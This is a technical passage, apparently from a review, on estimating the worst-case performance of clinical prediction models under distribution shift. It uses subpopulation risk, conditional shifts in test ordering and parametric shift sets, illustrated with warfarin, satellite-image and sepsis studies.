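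The certificate, like the worst-case risk, depends on $Z$. Including the outcome in $Z$ raises α* for a 20% error rate from 40% to 60%, even with the same model and patients. A certificate therefore can't be interpreted unless $Z$ is reported.

When the hospital has to fix α, Li and colleagues suggest basing it on the size of a group that matters. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group aged 50 or over makes up 5% of patients, so α = 5% covers it and every other group of similar size. Whether 5% is also small enough to cover a different hospital depends on how much hospitals differ.

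The analyst can also average the worst-case results for several subpopulation sizes. Giving equal weight to the overall error rate of 12% and the worst 20%'s rate of 30%, for example, yields 21%. These weighted averages connect worst-case risk with coherent risk measures, which financial mathematicians define by four axioms. One axiom requires that a model with a higher loss for every patient never gets a better score. Li and colleagues restate a known theorem that, under mild conditions, every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses is the highest value in some collection of such weighted averages. The KL and chi-squared worst cases are therefore also averages over the worst-performing subpopulations of different sizes, with the weights chosen as unfavourably as the limit allows.

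### Estimating the worst case from patient data

The formulas use conditional risks, but the data contain only individual losses. A patient whom the model misclassifies has a loss of 1, whether the model is wrong about 5% or 90% of similar patients. Ranking patients by their own losses would put all the errors at the top and give an error rate of 60% for the worst fifth in the example, the same answer as including the outcome in $Z$. The analyst therefore has to estimate the conditional risks first, which Li and colleagues do in the following steps, using patients outside the model's development data.

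1. Divide the patients into several equal parts, or folds, and set one aside.
2. On the remaining folds, fit a regression that predicts the loss from $Z$. Any machine-learning method will do.
3. Find the cut-off that a share α of the fitted risks exceed. This needs only $Z$, so patients without recorded outcomes can contribute.
4. In the fold set aside, average the highest α of the fitted risks, using the dual formula.
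5. Correct that average by comparing the fitted and actual losses of the patients above the cut-off.
6. Repeat with each fold in turn and average the results.

The correction in step 5 is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat q\}\,\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\big)$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the fitted risk, $\hat q$ the cut-off and $n$ the number of patients in the fold. Suppose the fold has 1,000 patients and α is 20%. The regression picks out the right 200, but it has pulled its predictions towards the overall average and gives them a risk of 24% instead of 30%. Without a correction, the estimate is 24%. In fact the model is wrong about 60 of the 200, so the correction adds 6 points and the estimate becomes 30%. When the cut-off selects exactly a share α of the fold, as here, the corrected estimate is simply the average observed loss of the patients whom the regression ranks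 as worst.

Any remaining error comes from picking the wrong patients, and moderate errors in the regression add little to it. If every fitted risk is within ε of the truth, a patient wrongly included has a true risk at most 2ε below that of a patient wrongly left out. The number of such mistakes is also roughly proportional to ε, because only patients near the cut-off can be misclassified. The total error is then proportional to ε², so halving the regression's error cuts the final error to about a quarter. Statisticians call an estimator with this property debiased, or Neyman orthogonal.

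Folds matter because a flexible regression can reproduce almost exactly the losses of the patients it was trained on. If it does, the corrections for those patients will be close to zero, and the ranking will partly reflect chance. Rotating the folds, called cross-fitting, avoids this while still using every patient.

Under their conditions, Li and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as it would for an ordinary average, where $n$ is now the total number of patients. The regression's error can shrink more slowly, as long as it shrinks slightly faster than $n^{-1/3}$. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus $1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$. The variance $\hat\sigma^2$ combines the spread of the fitted risks above the cut-off with the spread of actual losses around them. They also require the fitted risks to vary continuously near the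 cut-off, which fails when $Z$ has only a few values, as in the five-stratum example. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle that case by adding a little random noise to the fitted risks to break ties, which introduces a small bias that the analyst controls.

If the regression would be badly wrong even with unlimited data, its error can make the worst-case estimate too low but not too high. Kallus proves this for treatment effects. The patients the regression selects are a real group of share α, so their average can't be worse than that of the truly worst group. This is convenient for a policy analyst, because harm found in the selected group is real even if the regression is poor. A high estimate is likewise good evidence that a clinical model fails for some group of patients. But a hospital seeking reassurance can't rely on a low estimate, which may only mean that the regression failed to identify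 the worst group. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error.

### Small shares and rare failures

The smaller α is, the fewer patients the estimate is based on. With 10,000 patients and a 12% error rate, the 95% interval for the overall rate is about ±0.6 percentage points. If 30% of predictions are wrong among the worst 20% (2,000 patients), the interval for that group is about ±2 points. For the worst 5% (500 patients) with the same error rate, it is about ±4 points. These intervals are calculated as if the selected group were known, so they understate the uncertainty.

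*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* proves that, in the worst case, every estimator has an error of at least order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. Estimating performance in the worst 5% as precisely as an overall average can therefore take about 20 times as many patients. For bounded losses, the variance given by Subbaswamy and colleagues' formula grows roughly as 1/α, in line with this lower bound. The formula contains the factor 1/α², but the quantities it multiplies are zero for all but a share α of patients.

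Training a model to minimise this kind of risk is also harder at small shares. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) derives a lower bound, proportional to 1/α, on how far a training algorithm's result can fall short of the best candidate model. The paper also studies an estimator that truncates extreme losses to limit their influence. Truncation never raises a loss, so the truncated worst case is never above the true one. An evaluator who uses this estimator gets a more stable estimate but may understate the losses that prompted the evaluation.

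More seriously, the regression may miss a rare failure entirely. Suppose a tenth of the worst stratum, or 2% of all patients, have an error rate of 90%, and the rest of the stratum has 23%. A heavily smoothed regression predicts 30% for the whole stratum. Selecting the worst 2% by these predictions then means picking patients from the stratum more or less at random, and the corrected estimate is about 30% instead of 90%. The correction in step 5 can't help, because the selected patients do have an average error rate of about 30%.

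Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that regularisation, the standard way of keeping a regression from overfitting, can smooth over small regions of high loss in this way unless the dataset is large. Li and colleagues saw signs of this with one image classifier, for which the fitted risks were well below the most extreme observed losses. Some shortfall is inevitable because a conditional risk averages individual losses over patients, but they conclude that simple regressions may consistently underestimate conditional risk.

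Their theory gives only partial protection. One of their error bounds doesn't grow with the number of variables in $Z$, so analysts can define subpopulations by images or free text. But that bound includes the distance between the true conditional risk and the closest approximation the chosen type of regression can achieve, divided by α. Analysts can compare the regressions they have tried on held-out data, but this doesn't show how far the best one is from the truth.

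### A dispute about the cut-off

Subbaswamy and colleagues and Li and colleagues propose nearly the same estimator, but the later paper states that the earlier one "does not appear debiased". If that were right, errors in the estimated cut-off would directly affect the estimate of worst-case risk, and the earlier paper's confidence intervals could be wrong. Both papers cite *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) as a model. Jeong and Namkoong estimate the worst average treatment effect in any subpopulation of a given size.

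When the mix of all the chosen variables can change freely, Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the cut-off $\hat\eta$ on the other folds and insert it into the dual formula, so their estimate for a fold is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat\eta+\frac1\alpha(\hat\mu_i-\hat\eta)_+ +\frac1\alpha\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu_i\ge\hat\eta\}(\ell_i-\hat\mu_i)\Big]$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the fitted risk for patient $i$. Li and colleagues keep the last term but choose the $\eta$ in the first two afresh, by minimising over the fold set aside. They object that the earlier formula depends on two estimated quantities, the conditional risk and the cut-off, and therefore needs a correction for each. They add that its proof relies on Danskin's theorem, a result about differentiating the solution of an optimisation problem, although the formula contains no optimisation. Jeong and Namkoong, they say, did not treat the cut-off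 as a separate estimated quantity.

The earlier paper's proof contains an answer to the first objection. If the cut-off rises by a small amount $d$, the first term rises by $d$. The second term falls by $d/\alpha$ for each patient above the cut-off, and those patients make up a share $\alpha$, so its average also falls by $d$. The two changes cancel, so to first order an error in the cut-off has no effect and needs no separate correction. This is because the true cut-off minimises the dual formula, and a function is flat at its minimum.

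For example, suppose conditional risks are spread evenly between 0 and 40%, and α is 20%. The true cut-off is then 32% and the worst-case risk is 36%. A cut-off of 31% gives an estimate of 36.06%, and a cut-off of 30% gives 36.25%. Doubling the error in the cut-off quadruples the error in the estimate, as expected with a debiased estimator.

The criticism therefore looks mistaken on the central point. The 2021 proof is untidy. It uses α for the included share, whereas the main text uses it for the excluded share, and it applies Danskin's theorem where ordinary differentiation is enough. But neither flaw affects the cancellation, provided that no cluster of patients sits exactly at the cut-off. Kallus supports the same conclusion without referring to the dispute. Kallus's estimator for treatment effects has the same structure and takes its cut-off from the other folds, and Kallus proves that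 small errors in the cut-off and in the other estimated quantities have no first-order effect.

Subbaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The disagreement matters little in practice. With the same regression and the same cut-off, the two estimates differ only in whether the first two terms are at their minimum, so the earlier estimate is never lower. In the numerical example, the gap is a quarter of a point even when the cut-off is off by two points. More seriously, both estimators miss a group that the regression has smoothed away.

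*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) chooses treatment policies by the average outcome among the worst-off fraction α of people under each policy, so α = 1 gives the ordinary average. Its debiased method searches for the policy and the cut-off together, but the paper notes that an estimated quantile could replace the search for the cut-off.

### Warfarin doses and satellite images

The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can have serious side effects. Earlier research had found that a simple linear model predicts the dose as well, on average, as more complex ones. Li and colleagues tested whether this also holds for the patients for whom each model predicts worst. They used records of 4,788 patients, whose doses clinicians had found by trial and error. They compared linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and XGBoost, a method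 that combines many small decision trees. The loss was the squared error in predicting the square root of the dose. $Z$ contained all the models' features, including demographic, genetic and clinical information.

The linear model's worst-case loss stayed close to that of the others at every subpopulation size down to 5%, which supports choosing it for its simplicity. But all four models could do much worse in small subpopulations. At α = 5%, the loss was up to six times the average, which means that 5% of patients accounted for up to 30% of the total loss. The theoretical maximum is 20 times the average, which would occur if they accounted for all of it.

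Since four different models deteriorate by similar amounts, the worst group may consist largely of patients whose doses are hard to predict from the recorded features. In that case another model of the same kind wouldn't help, and clinicians would need more information about those patients or closer monitoring after the first dose. The study doesn't settle this, and the precision of its estimates for small shares is also unclear. Five per cent of the 4,788 patients is about 240, and the error bars show variation over 50 random seeds, not the uncertainty from sampling patients.

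The warfarin study has no second population in which to check the bounds, so Li and colleagues used satellite images, where the task is to assign each image to one of 62 types of building or land use. They compared four classifiers on images from 2002 to 2013, then tested each on images from 2016 to 2018. Two were versions of a network called DenseNet, one with ordinary training and one with a method meant to make it rely on patterns that hold in every setting. The third was a Dual Path Network, and the fourth was based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The loss was cross-entropy, which is large when a model gives the true category a low probability.

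| Classifier | Accuracy, 2002–13 | Loss, 2002–13 | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Loss, 2016–18 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–18 | Loss in Africa, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, robust training | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| Dual Path Network | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

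On the older images, the four models had nearly the same accuracy, and the DenseNet with robust training had the lowest average loss. The CLIP-based classifier had the lowest worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as α shrank. $Z$ was the location, region, year and cloud cover of each image, with or without its true category. On the later images, which were not used in the worst-case estimates, the CLIP-based classifier performed best both overall and in Africa, the region where all four models were least accurate.

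Two further comparisons had the same result. Each paired a CLIP-based classifier with an older network that had nearly the same average loss and accuracy on the early images. At α = 10%, the CLIP-based classifier had a worst-case loss of 3.47 against the older network's 5.05 in the first pair, and 3.54 against 6.07 in the second. On the later images, the losses were 2.85 against 3.36 in the first pair and 3.08 against 3.68 in the second.

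These three successes are encouraging, but they cover a narrow range of comparisons. Each one compares CLIP with networks pre-trained on a much smaller image collection, and the researchers included CLIP because earlier work had already found it robust. The way they matched the classifiers may also have helped it. In the main comparison, the CLIP-based classifier originally had an average loss of 1.6, and they adjusted the confidence of its predictions until its average loss was as high as the worst competitor's. If they did this by making the predictions less confident, as the narrow spread of its later losses suggests, the adjustment alone would have reduced its worst-case loss. In the extreme, a classifier that gives all 62 categories equal probability has a loss of 4.13 on every image, so its worst-case loss equals its average loss.

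Such an adjustment doesn't change which category a classifier ranks first, so it can't explain the differences in accuracy. The CLIP-based classifier lost 5 points of accuracy between the two periods, while the others lost 8, and in Africa it was at least 5 points more accurate than the others. The worst-case figure therefore correctly identified a classifier that stayed more accurate, although part of its advantage in loss may come from the adjustment.

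The study tests the ranking of classifiers, not whether the bounds hold. The later images include new construction and a different mix of categories, so they may not resemble any subpopulation of the older ones. A hospital that wants to know how bad performance could get needs more than a correct ranking. Subbaswamy and colleagues come closer to answering that question by comparing a predicted worst case with a second hospital's sepsis data, but their comparison covers only a shift in how clinicians order tests.

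## Shifts confined to chosen variables

Two hospitals can treat similar patients but order different tests for them. That can harm a prediction model's accuracy, because many models use a clinician's decision to order a test as a sign of illness. A model that needs a bilirubin result, for example, may also include a yes-or-no variable for whether anyone measured bilirubin. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* warns that models built this way may not transfer to places with different measurement protocols. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) attributes such differences to medical training, policy and insurance incentives. Testing practice also changes over time. Among US patients with suspected sepsis, the share who had a lactate test within 24 hours rose from 55.1% in late 2013 to 76.7% in late 2017, according to *Association Between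 Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*.

The worst subpopulation of a given size can't isolate a change like this, because its patients may be older and sicker as well as differently tested. *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) is an earlier version of the 2021 paper whose estimator the previous section described. It gives a method for separating changes in testing from changes in the patients themselves. In one of the paper's tests on a real diagnostic model, the worst 60% of patients had a very different age distribution from the full population when all the features could shift, but nearly the same one when only test ordering could.

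### Immutable and mutable variables

The analyst divides all the variables, including the outcome, into three groups. Immutable variables, $I$, keep their source distribution. Mutable variables, $M$, may become more or less common among patients who share the same immutable values. The remaining variables, $V$, depend on $I$ and $M$ exactly as they did in the source. The source distribution is the product

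$$P_S(I)\;P_S(M\mid I)\;P_S(V\mid M,I)$$

and only the middle factor changes. To study test ordering, the analyst might make age and disease status immutable and the test order mutable. To study an ageing population, age would be mutable instead. With no immutable variables and every covariate mutable, the shift is ordinary covariate shift.

For a subpopulation share α, the worst-case risk is

$$\max_{h}\ \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[h(M,I)\,\mu(M,I)\big]\quad\text{with } 0\le h\le 1 \text{ and } \mathbb{E}_S[h\mid I]=\alpha$$

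where $\mu(M,I)$ is the conditional risk and $h$ is the fraction of each kind of patient that the subpopulation includes. The last condition is the new one. It must hold for every value of $I$, so a worst half contains half of the septic patients and half of the others, half of the 80-year-olds and half of the 30-year-olds. The worst case therefore can't come from replacing one immutable group with another, and it is never higher than the worst case without the condition.

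The dual formula changes in one respect. The single cut-off becomes a function of the immutable variables:

$$\min_{\eta(\cdot)}\ \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\eta(I)+\frac1\alpha\big(\mu(M,I)-\eta(I)\big)_+\Big]$$

The debiased estimator still works, but the analyst now has to fit this function by quantile regression, which is harder than finding one number. Overlap also has to hold within each immutable group. If clinicians in the source never order a test for a certain kind of patient, the analyst can't estimate from the data how the model would perform if they did.

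### A worked example

Suppose a model diagnoses a disease that 10% of patients have. Its error rate depends on whether clinicians ordered a particular test.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Proportion tested | Error if tested | Error if not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Sick | 10% | 60% | 15% | 40% |

The error rate is 8% for healthy patients, 25% for sick ones and 9.7% overall.

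If disease status is immutable, the worst half is taken separately among healthy and sick patients. Among healthy patients, the model does worst on the fifth who are tested. They make up 40% of the worst half, whose error rate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5%, or 11%. Among sick patients, the model does worst on those not tested. They make up 80% of the worst half, whose error rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15%, or 35%. Prevalence is still 10%, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 35%, or 13.4%. The dual gives the same answer, with a cut-off of 5% for healthy patients and 15% for sick ones.

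Without the condition, the worst half includes every sick patient, all the tested healthy patients and some of the untested healthy ones. Its error rate is 14.4%, but this reflects both a change in testing and a doubling of disease prevalence to 20%. The difference grows as the share of patients shrinks.

| Share α | Worst-case error, disease status fixed | Worst-case error, nothing fixed | Prevalence, nothing fixed |
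|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 13.4% | 14.4% | 20% |
| 20% | 22% | 24% | 20% |
| 10% | 22% | 28% | 40% |
| 4% | 22% | 40% | 100% |

With disease status fixed, the worst-case error rate stops rising at 22%. At that point, clinicians test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which is the worst testing pattern for the model. A hospital that could accept a 22% error rate wouldn't need to choose α.

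Disease prevalence can change even when disease status is left out of the calculation. If the subpopulation depends only on whether a test was ordered, the worst half has an error rate of 12.6% and a prevalence of 14.7%. Prevalence rises because the worst half has more tested patients, who are more often sick.

The immutable variables can also be distributed differently at the new hospital. Since the calculation treats each immutable group separately, the analyst can reweight the results by the new hospital's proportions. At a prevalence of 12%, the 11% and 35% above combine to 13.9%.

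A worst case can be unrealistic even when disease status is fixed. In the worst half, clinicians test 40% of healthy patients but only 20% of sick ones. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* objects to this kind of clinical implausibility.

### When the shift amounts to a change of policy

The calculation compares patients who differ in whether they had a test, but a hospital usually wants to know what would happen if clinicians followed a different rule for ordering it. The comparison answers that question if the immutable variables, $I$, include everything on which clinicians base the decision. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove this for a single mutable variable, provided that no unrecorded variable influences two or more of the recorded ones and that $I$ contains every recorded variable that the mutable one doesn't affect. A new ordering rule then changes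 neither the patients' immutable variables nor how later variables, such as the test result, depend on the order.

Confounding by an unrecorded variable breaks this link. Suppose that a fifth of healthy patients look unwell, and that clinicians test all of these and no other healthy patients. Suppose also that the model is wrong about 20% of healthy patients who look unwell and 5% of those who don't, whether or not they are tested. Doubling testing among healthy patients would then leave the model's error rate among them at 8%, but the calculation gives 11% because it assumes that newly tested patients resemble those already tested. The 11% describes a hospital where twice as many healthy patients look unwell, which is a change in patients rather than policy. Confounding can also make the calculated figure too low, for instance when clinicians mostly test patients about whom the model would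 rarely be wrong without the test.

The paper extends the proof to some cases with unrecorded variables. The analyst adds to $I$ the recorded variables connected to the test order through hidden common causes, along with their direct causes. For example, if a patient's appearance affects both the decision to test and the vital signs taken beforehand, the vital signs become immutable. This remedy fails if the hidden cause also affects something that happens after the decision, because the relation between the test order and later events would then change with the policy. The remedy also requires a correct causal diagram. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* lists the correct choice of mutable and immutable variables among the method's main assumptions.

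### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method from the position of a regulator deciding whether a sepsis model will be safe at hospitals that order tests differently. They used 278,947 emergency department encounters, 2.1% of them with sepsis, from four years at a real hospital they call Hospital A (not the invented hospital A of earlier examples). They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the rest. Its inputs were 17 features from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics, plus indicators of which tests clinicians had ordered. They treated disease status, age and sex as immutable and test ordering as mutable.

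Few clinicians could say whether a subpopulation share of 47% is plausible, so the researchers converted each share into the highest testing rate it allows. Clinicians at Hospital A ordered the test for 11% of patients. For a share α, no group's testing rate can rise by more than a factor of 1/α, so the overall rate can't exceed 11%/α, which is about 23% for a share of 47%. After consulting clinical experts, the researchers took 50% as the highest plausible rate, which corresponds to a share of 21%.

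They then compared the estimate with the model's accuracy at a second hospital, Hospital B, using 96,574 encounters. The two hospitals had similar age distributions, and 42% of patients at A and 39% at B were female. The main difference was in lactate tests, which clinicians ordered for 11% of patients at A and 23% at B. They ordered white blood cell counts about equally often at both. The researchers predicted that the model's accuracy at B would be no lower than the worst case for a share of 47%. The observed accuracy was almost equal to that worst case.

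The match is closer than the bound required, since any higher accuracy would also have satisfied it. But the near-equality is hard to interpret, because a share of 47% is the smallest shift that can produce a 23% testing rate, and the worst population at that share is not necessarily one in which clinicians simply test more people. If Hospital B's testing pattern was milder than the worst one, accuracy there should have been noticeably above the bound, unless something else lowered it.

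A change in prevalence may have contributed to the observed drop in accuracy. The bound assumes that prevalence stays the same, but sepsis occurred in 2.1% of encounters at A and 2.8% at B. A classifier that always predicted "no sepsis" would therefore be 97.9% accurate at A and 97.2% at B. The paper notes that small changes in accuracy represent large changes in practical performance when a disease is this rare, so this difference of 0.7 percentage points could be a substantial part of the drop.

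Reading the shift as a change in test-ordering policy is also doubtful, because the analysis assumes that ordering depends only on disease status, age and sex. Clinicians presumably also order lactate because of a fever, a fast pulse or low blood pressure, and vital signs were not among the immutable variables. Disease status may not be immutable, since ordering habits can affect how many patients meet a definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one model's discrimination, precision and lead time varied substantially with the definition.

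### A shift-stable model and a bedside score

The researchers also trained a second random forest meant to be stable when test ordering changes. They estimated how likely each patient was to have the tests that clinicians ordered, given disease status, age and sex, and weighted each patient by the inverse of that probability. In the weighted data, test orders are roughly unrelated to sepsis, so the model is less likely to learn to treat an order as a sign of the disease.

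The stable model had higher worst-case accuracy than the ordinary one at almost every share. The 2020 version of the paper uses the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts "no sepsis" as a minimum standard. The ordinary model fell below this standard at shares under 35%, equivalent to a testing rate of roughly 30%, while the stable model stayed above it down to the 21% limit. The evidence at that limit is limited because only about 210 of the 10,000 evaluation patients have sepsis, and a fifth of those is about 40. The paper advises caution about estimates for large shifts.

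When disease status, age and sex could shift along with test ordering, both models fell below the standard after even small shifts, and their worst-case accuracies were nearly identical. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the stable model is safe under changes in testing but not under broad changes in the patient population. The claim about testing follows from their estimates, given the assumptions about test ordering. The claim about the patient population depends on a standard that stays at 97.9% while prevalence rises. In a subpopulation of 90% of patients, prevalence can reach 2.3%. The classifier that always predicts "no sepsis" would then be only 97.7% accurate and fail the standard that it defines, so a model that fails the standard isn't necessarily worse than that classifier.

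A regulator might prefer to compare the model with what clinicians already use. The 2021 version of the paper introduces qSOFA, a bedside score based on breathing rate, systolic blood pressure and level of consciousness. It suits this shift because it uses no laboratory tests, so a change in test ordering can't alter a patient's score. But accuracy is a poor basis for the comparison. A score that caught half of septic patients and raised a false alarm for 5% of the others would be 94.1% accurate, below the classifier that catches nobody. Beating such a score on accuracy would be easy and would be little evidence of clinical value. How hard a score is to beat also depends on the setting. In a hospital-wide cohort, *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that fixed-rule scores lost discrimination in services where their component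 variables were less informative, while machine-learning models were more stable.

### What one pair of hospitals can show

The researchers compared hospitals A and B, which belong to the same health network, because they had similar patients but different testing rates. The comparison is a good demonstration that changes in test ordering can matter and that the method can produce a bound close to real performance. It can't show how often the bound would hold elsewhere, because a method whose bounds failed at half of all hospitals would still have an even chance of passing a test at one.

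Changes in performance between hospitals also vary greatly in size. In 82 external validations of intensive-care models, *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found an average fall in AUROC of 0.037, with individual changes ranging from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140. The four-system sepsis study by Wong and colleagues would allow a harder test of a bound. Analysts could compute the bound at each system and count how many of the other three had performance within it, including those where patients, testing and outcome definitions all differed.

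### Finding the patients behind a worst case

A hospital can't tell from a worst-case figure which patients are at risk. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that companies analysing subgroups for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally have to know in advance which groups matter. The FDA funded the work on the sepsis model, and some FDA researchers later helped turn the method into AFISP, a tool for finding such groups, which is described in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024).

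The analyst chooses the features that may define a subgroup and finds the largest worst-performing subset in which the model falls below a minimum standard. A second algorithm searches for short rules, such as "sepsis and anaemia", that distinguish patients in this subset from everyone else. The analyst keeps the rules that describe groups in which the model performs significantly below the standard.

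The researchers applied AFISP to a model that predicts deterioration in patients outside intensive care, using 60,998 encounters at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. They allowed 91 features, mostly other illnesses, to define subgroups and held none of them fixed. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5% of patients. They extracted 13 subgroups from the worst 10%. The lowest AUROC among these subgroups was 0.81, in 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 subgroups combined two features, so checking one feature at a time would not have identified them.

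An exhaustive search of all 34,716 groups defined by one or two features found 748 with poor performance, including all 13 that AFISP found. Many of the 748 overlapped heavily, and the search takes far longer as the number of features grows. But AFISP misses more groups. In simulations with one planted problem group, AFISP found it 83% of the time, compared with 95% for the exhaustive search.

Adding training data from the worst subgroup raised the AUROC both in that subgroup and overall, so the model had not performed poorly there only because these patients are hard to predict. It is less clear how well the list of subgroups would hold up elsewhere. The researchers had no data from outside the network, and they measured performance in the same encounters they had used to find the subgroups, which tends to exaggerate how poorly the model performs in the selected ones.

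Medical images often come with few recorded characteristics from which to build such rules. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) instead grouped chest X-rays by numerical summaries of the images and by a model's predictions of whether the heart was enlarged. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups, a wider spread than across groups defined by sex, age, race or type of image.

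Grouping patients by the model's own predictions risks putting its doubtful positives together, though no hospital would receive only those patients. In the most extreme group, the model called nearly every image positive, so its accuracy of 0.61 is simply the proportion of patients who had the condition. Other groups were easier to connect to clinical practice. One with an accuracy of 0.76 was associated with pacemakers, whose frequency could differ between hospitals.

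Once outcomes arrive from the second hospital, analysts can check whether they made the right variables mutable. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test whether a model's performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance in any subgroup above a chosen size. They test separately for losses due to a changed patient mix and those due to changed outcome probabilities. If they find a loss, they test whether a shift in a few variables could explain it. At Hospital B, for example, such an analysis might have helped separate the effect of lactate ordering from that of higher sepsis prevalence. The method treats a set of variables as a possible explanation when the data fail to rule it out, so many explanations can remain when the sample is small.

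## Shifts described by a few parameters

Even when an analyst varies the right variables, the worst case can still be unlike any real hospital. In the worst case from the previous section's worked example, clinicians tested every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams, Oberst and Sontag raise this objection to conditional subpopulations in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, and propose describing a shift by a few parameters with stated limits.

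In an illustrative simulation, half of the patients have a disease. Clinicians order a laboratory test for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. Test results average −0.5 in healthy patients and 0.5 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A diagnostic model uses whether the test was ordered and, if so, its result, and is 75% accurate.

### Why small shares give absurd testing patterns

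In a group of 100 healthy and 100 sick patients from this population, a subpopulation with a share of 20% contains 20 healthy patients and 20 sick ones if disease status is immutable. The diagnostic model does worst on healthy patients with a test and on sick patients without one. There are 27 of each, so the worst subpopulation can consist entirely of such patients at this share or any other below 27%.

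A larger share has to include some other patients as well, but the testing pattern is already odd at moderate shares.

| Subpopulation share | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 73% |
| 80% | 34% | 66% |
| 50% | 54% | 46% |
| 35% | 77% | 23% |
| 27% or less | 100% | 0% |

When the share is below 54%, clinicians test healthy patients more often than sick ones. An analyst can raise the share to rule this out, but because the share controls only the size of the shift and not its form, raising it also rules out large, plausible changes in testing.

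Distance limits pose the same dilemma. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) points out that a causal model can narrow the set by specifying which mechanisms may change.

### Adding to the log-odds

A mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its causes, such as the probability that clinicians order a test for a patient of a given age and disease status. For a yes-or-no variable, Thams and colleagues change the mechanism by adding a number δ to its log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If $O=1$ means that clinicians order the test, and η(Z) is the log-odds at the source for patients with characteristics $Z$, the new probability is

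$$P_\delta(O=1\mid Z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\eta(Z)+\delta)}}$$

Nothing changes when δ = 0, but when δ = 1 the odds of being tested are multiplied by 2.7, so the testing rate rises from 27% to 50% among healthy patients and from 73% to 88% among sick ones. The analyst can use one δ for everyone, separate values for healthy and sick patients, or a value that varies with age. Limits on these values define the uncertainty set, which the paper calls a parametric robustness set. Everything else, such as disease prevalence and the results of patients who have the test, stays the same as at the source.

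Shifting the log-odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1 and makes changes to common and rare events more comparable. An increase of 10 percentage points is modest for an event with a probability of 60% but enormous for one at 0.01%. A shift δ in the log-odds that raises 60% to 70% raises 0.01% only to 0.016%.

When δ is the same for all patients, each value corresponds to exactly one overall testing rate. Since clinicians don't think in log-odds, an analyst can ask them about a change in that rate, such as a fall from 20% to 15%, and then find the matching δ by trial and error.

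The method also works for other distributions in the exponential family, which includes the normal and Poisson distributions. For age, δ could shift the mean by some number of standard deviations. Several mechanisms can change at once, so the set can include hospitals with both older patients and a different testing policy. A mechanism can also depend on a variable that didn't affect it at the source, as long as this creates no causal loop.

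The analyst has to define the mechanism carefully. Suppose clinicians test older patients more often, but the analyst changes the probability of a test given disease status alone and keeps the age distribution fixed within each combination of disease status and testing. More testing then makes the shifted population older, which no testing policy can do. The calculation is still correct for that population, but the result doesn't describe a change in testing policy.

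### Narrowing the set with clinicians

Thams and colleagues suggest starting with a wide set of shifts, showing clinicians the worst case, and tightening the limits if the clinicians find it unrealistic. They demonstrate this in three rounds with the simulated population.

| Limits on the shift | Worst-case accuracy | Testing in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 16% | All healthy patients, no sick ones |
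| Changes for sick and healthy patients differ by at most 1 in log-odds | 50% | Nobody |
| Same change for everyone, overall testing falls by at most 20 points | 69% | 11% of healthy patients, 49% of sick ones |

The last of these describes a hospital with fewer resources for testing, which a clinician could recognise. The 69% accuracy isn't necessarily more lenient than a figure from a subpopulation method, because the worst conditional subpopulation with an 80% share has the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point, though with a different testing pattern.

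The paper suggests showing clinicians the worst-case loss alongside the testing rates, but clinicians who see a bad result may be quicker to call the shift behind it unrealistic. It would be safer to show them only the testing rates until they have set the limits.

### Estimating the risk by weighting

As under covariate shift, an analyst can estimate the risk by weighting each source patient's loss by the density ratio. For a yes-or-no variable, this ratio is

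$$w_\delta=e^{\delta O}\,\frac{1+e^{\eta(Z)}}{1+e^{\eta(Z)+\delta}}$$

With δ = 1, a healthy patient who had a test gets a weight of 1.86 and one who didn't gets 0.68, which brings the testing rate among healthy patients to 50%. This method is called importance weighting, and here it requires a model of how clinicians order tests.

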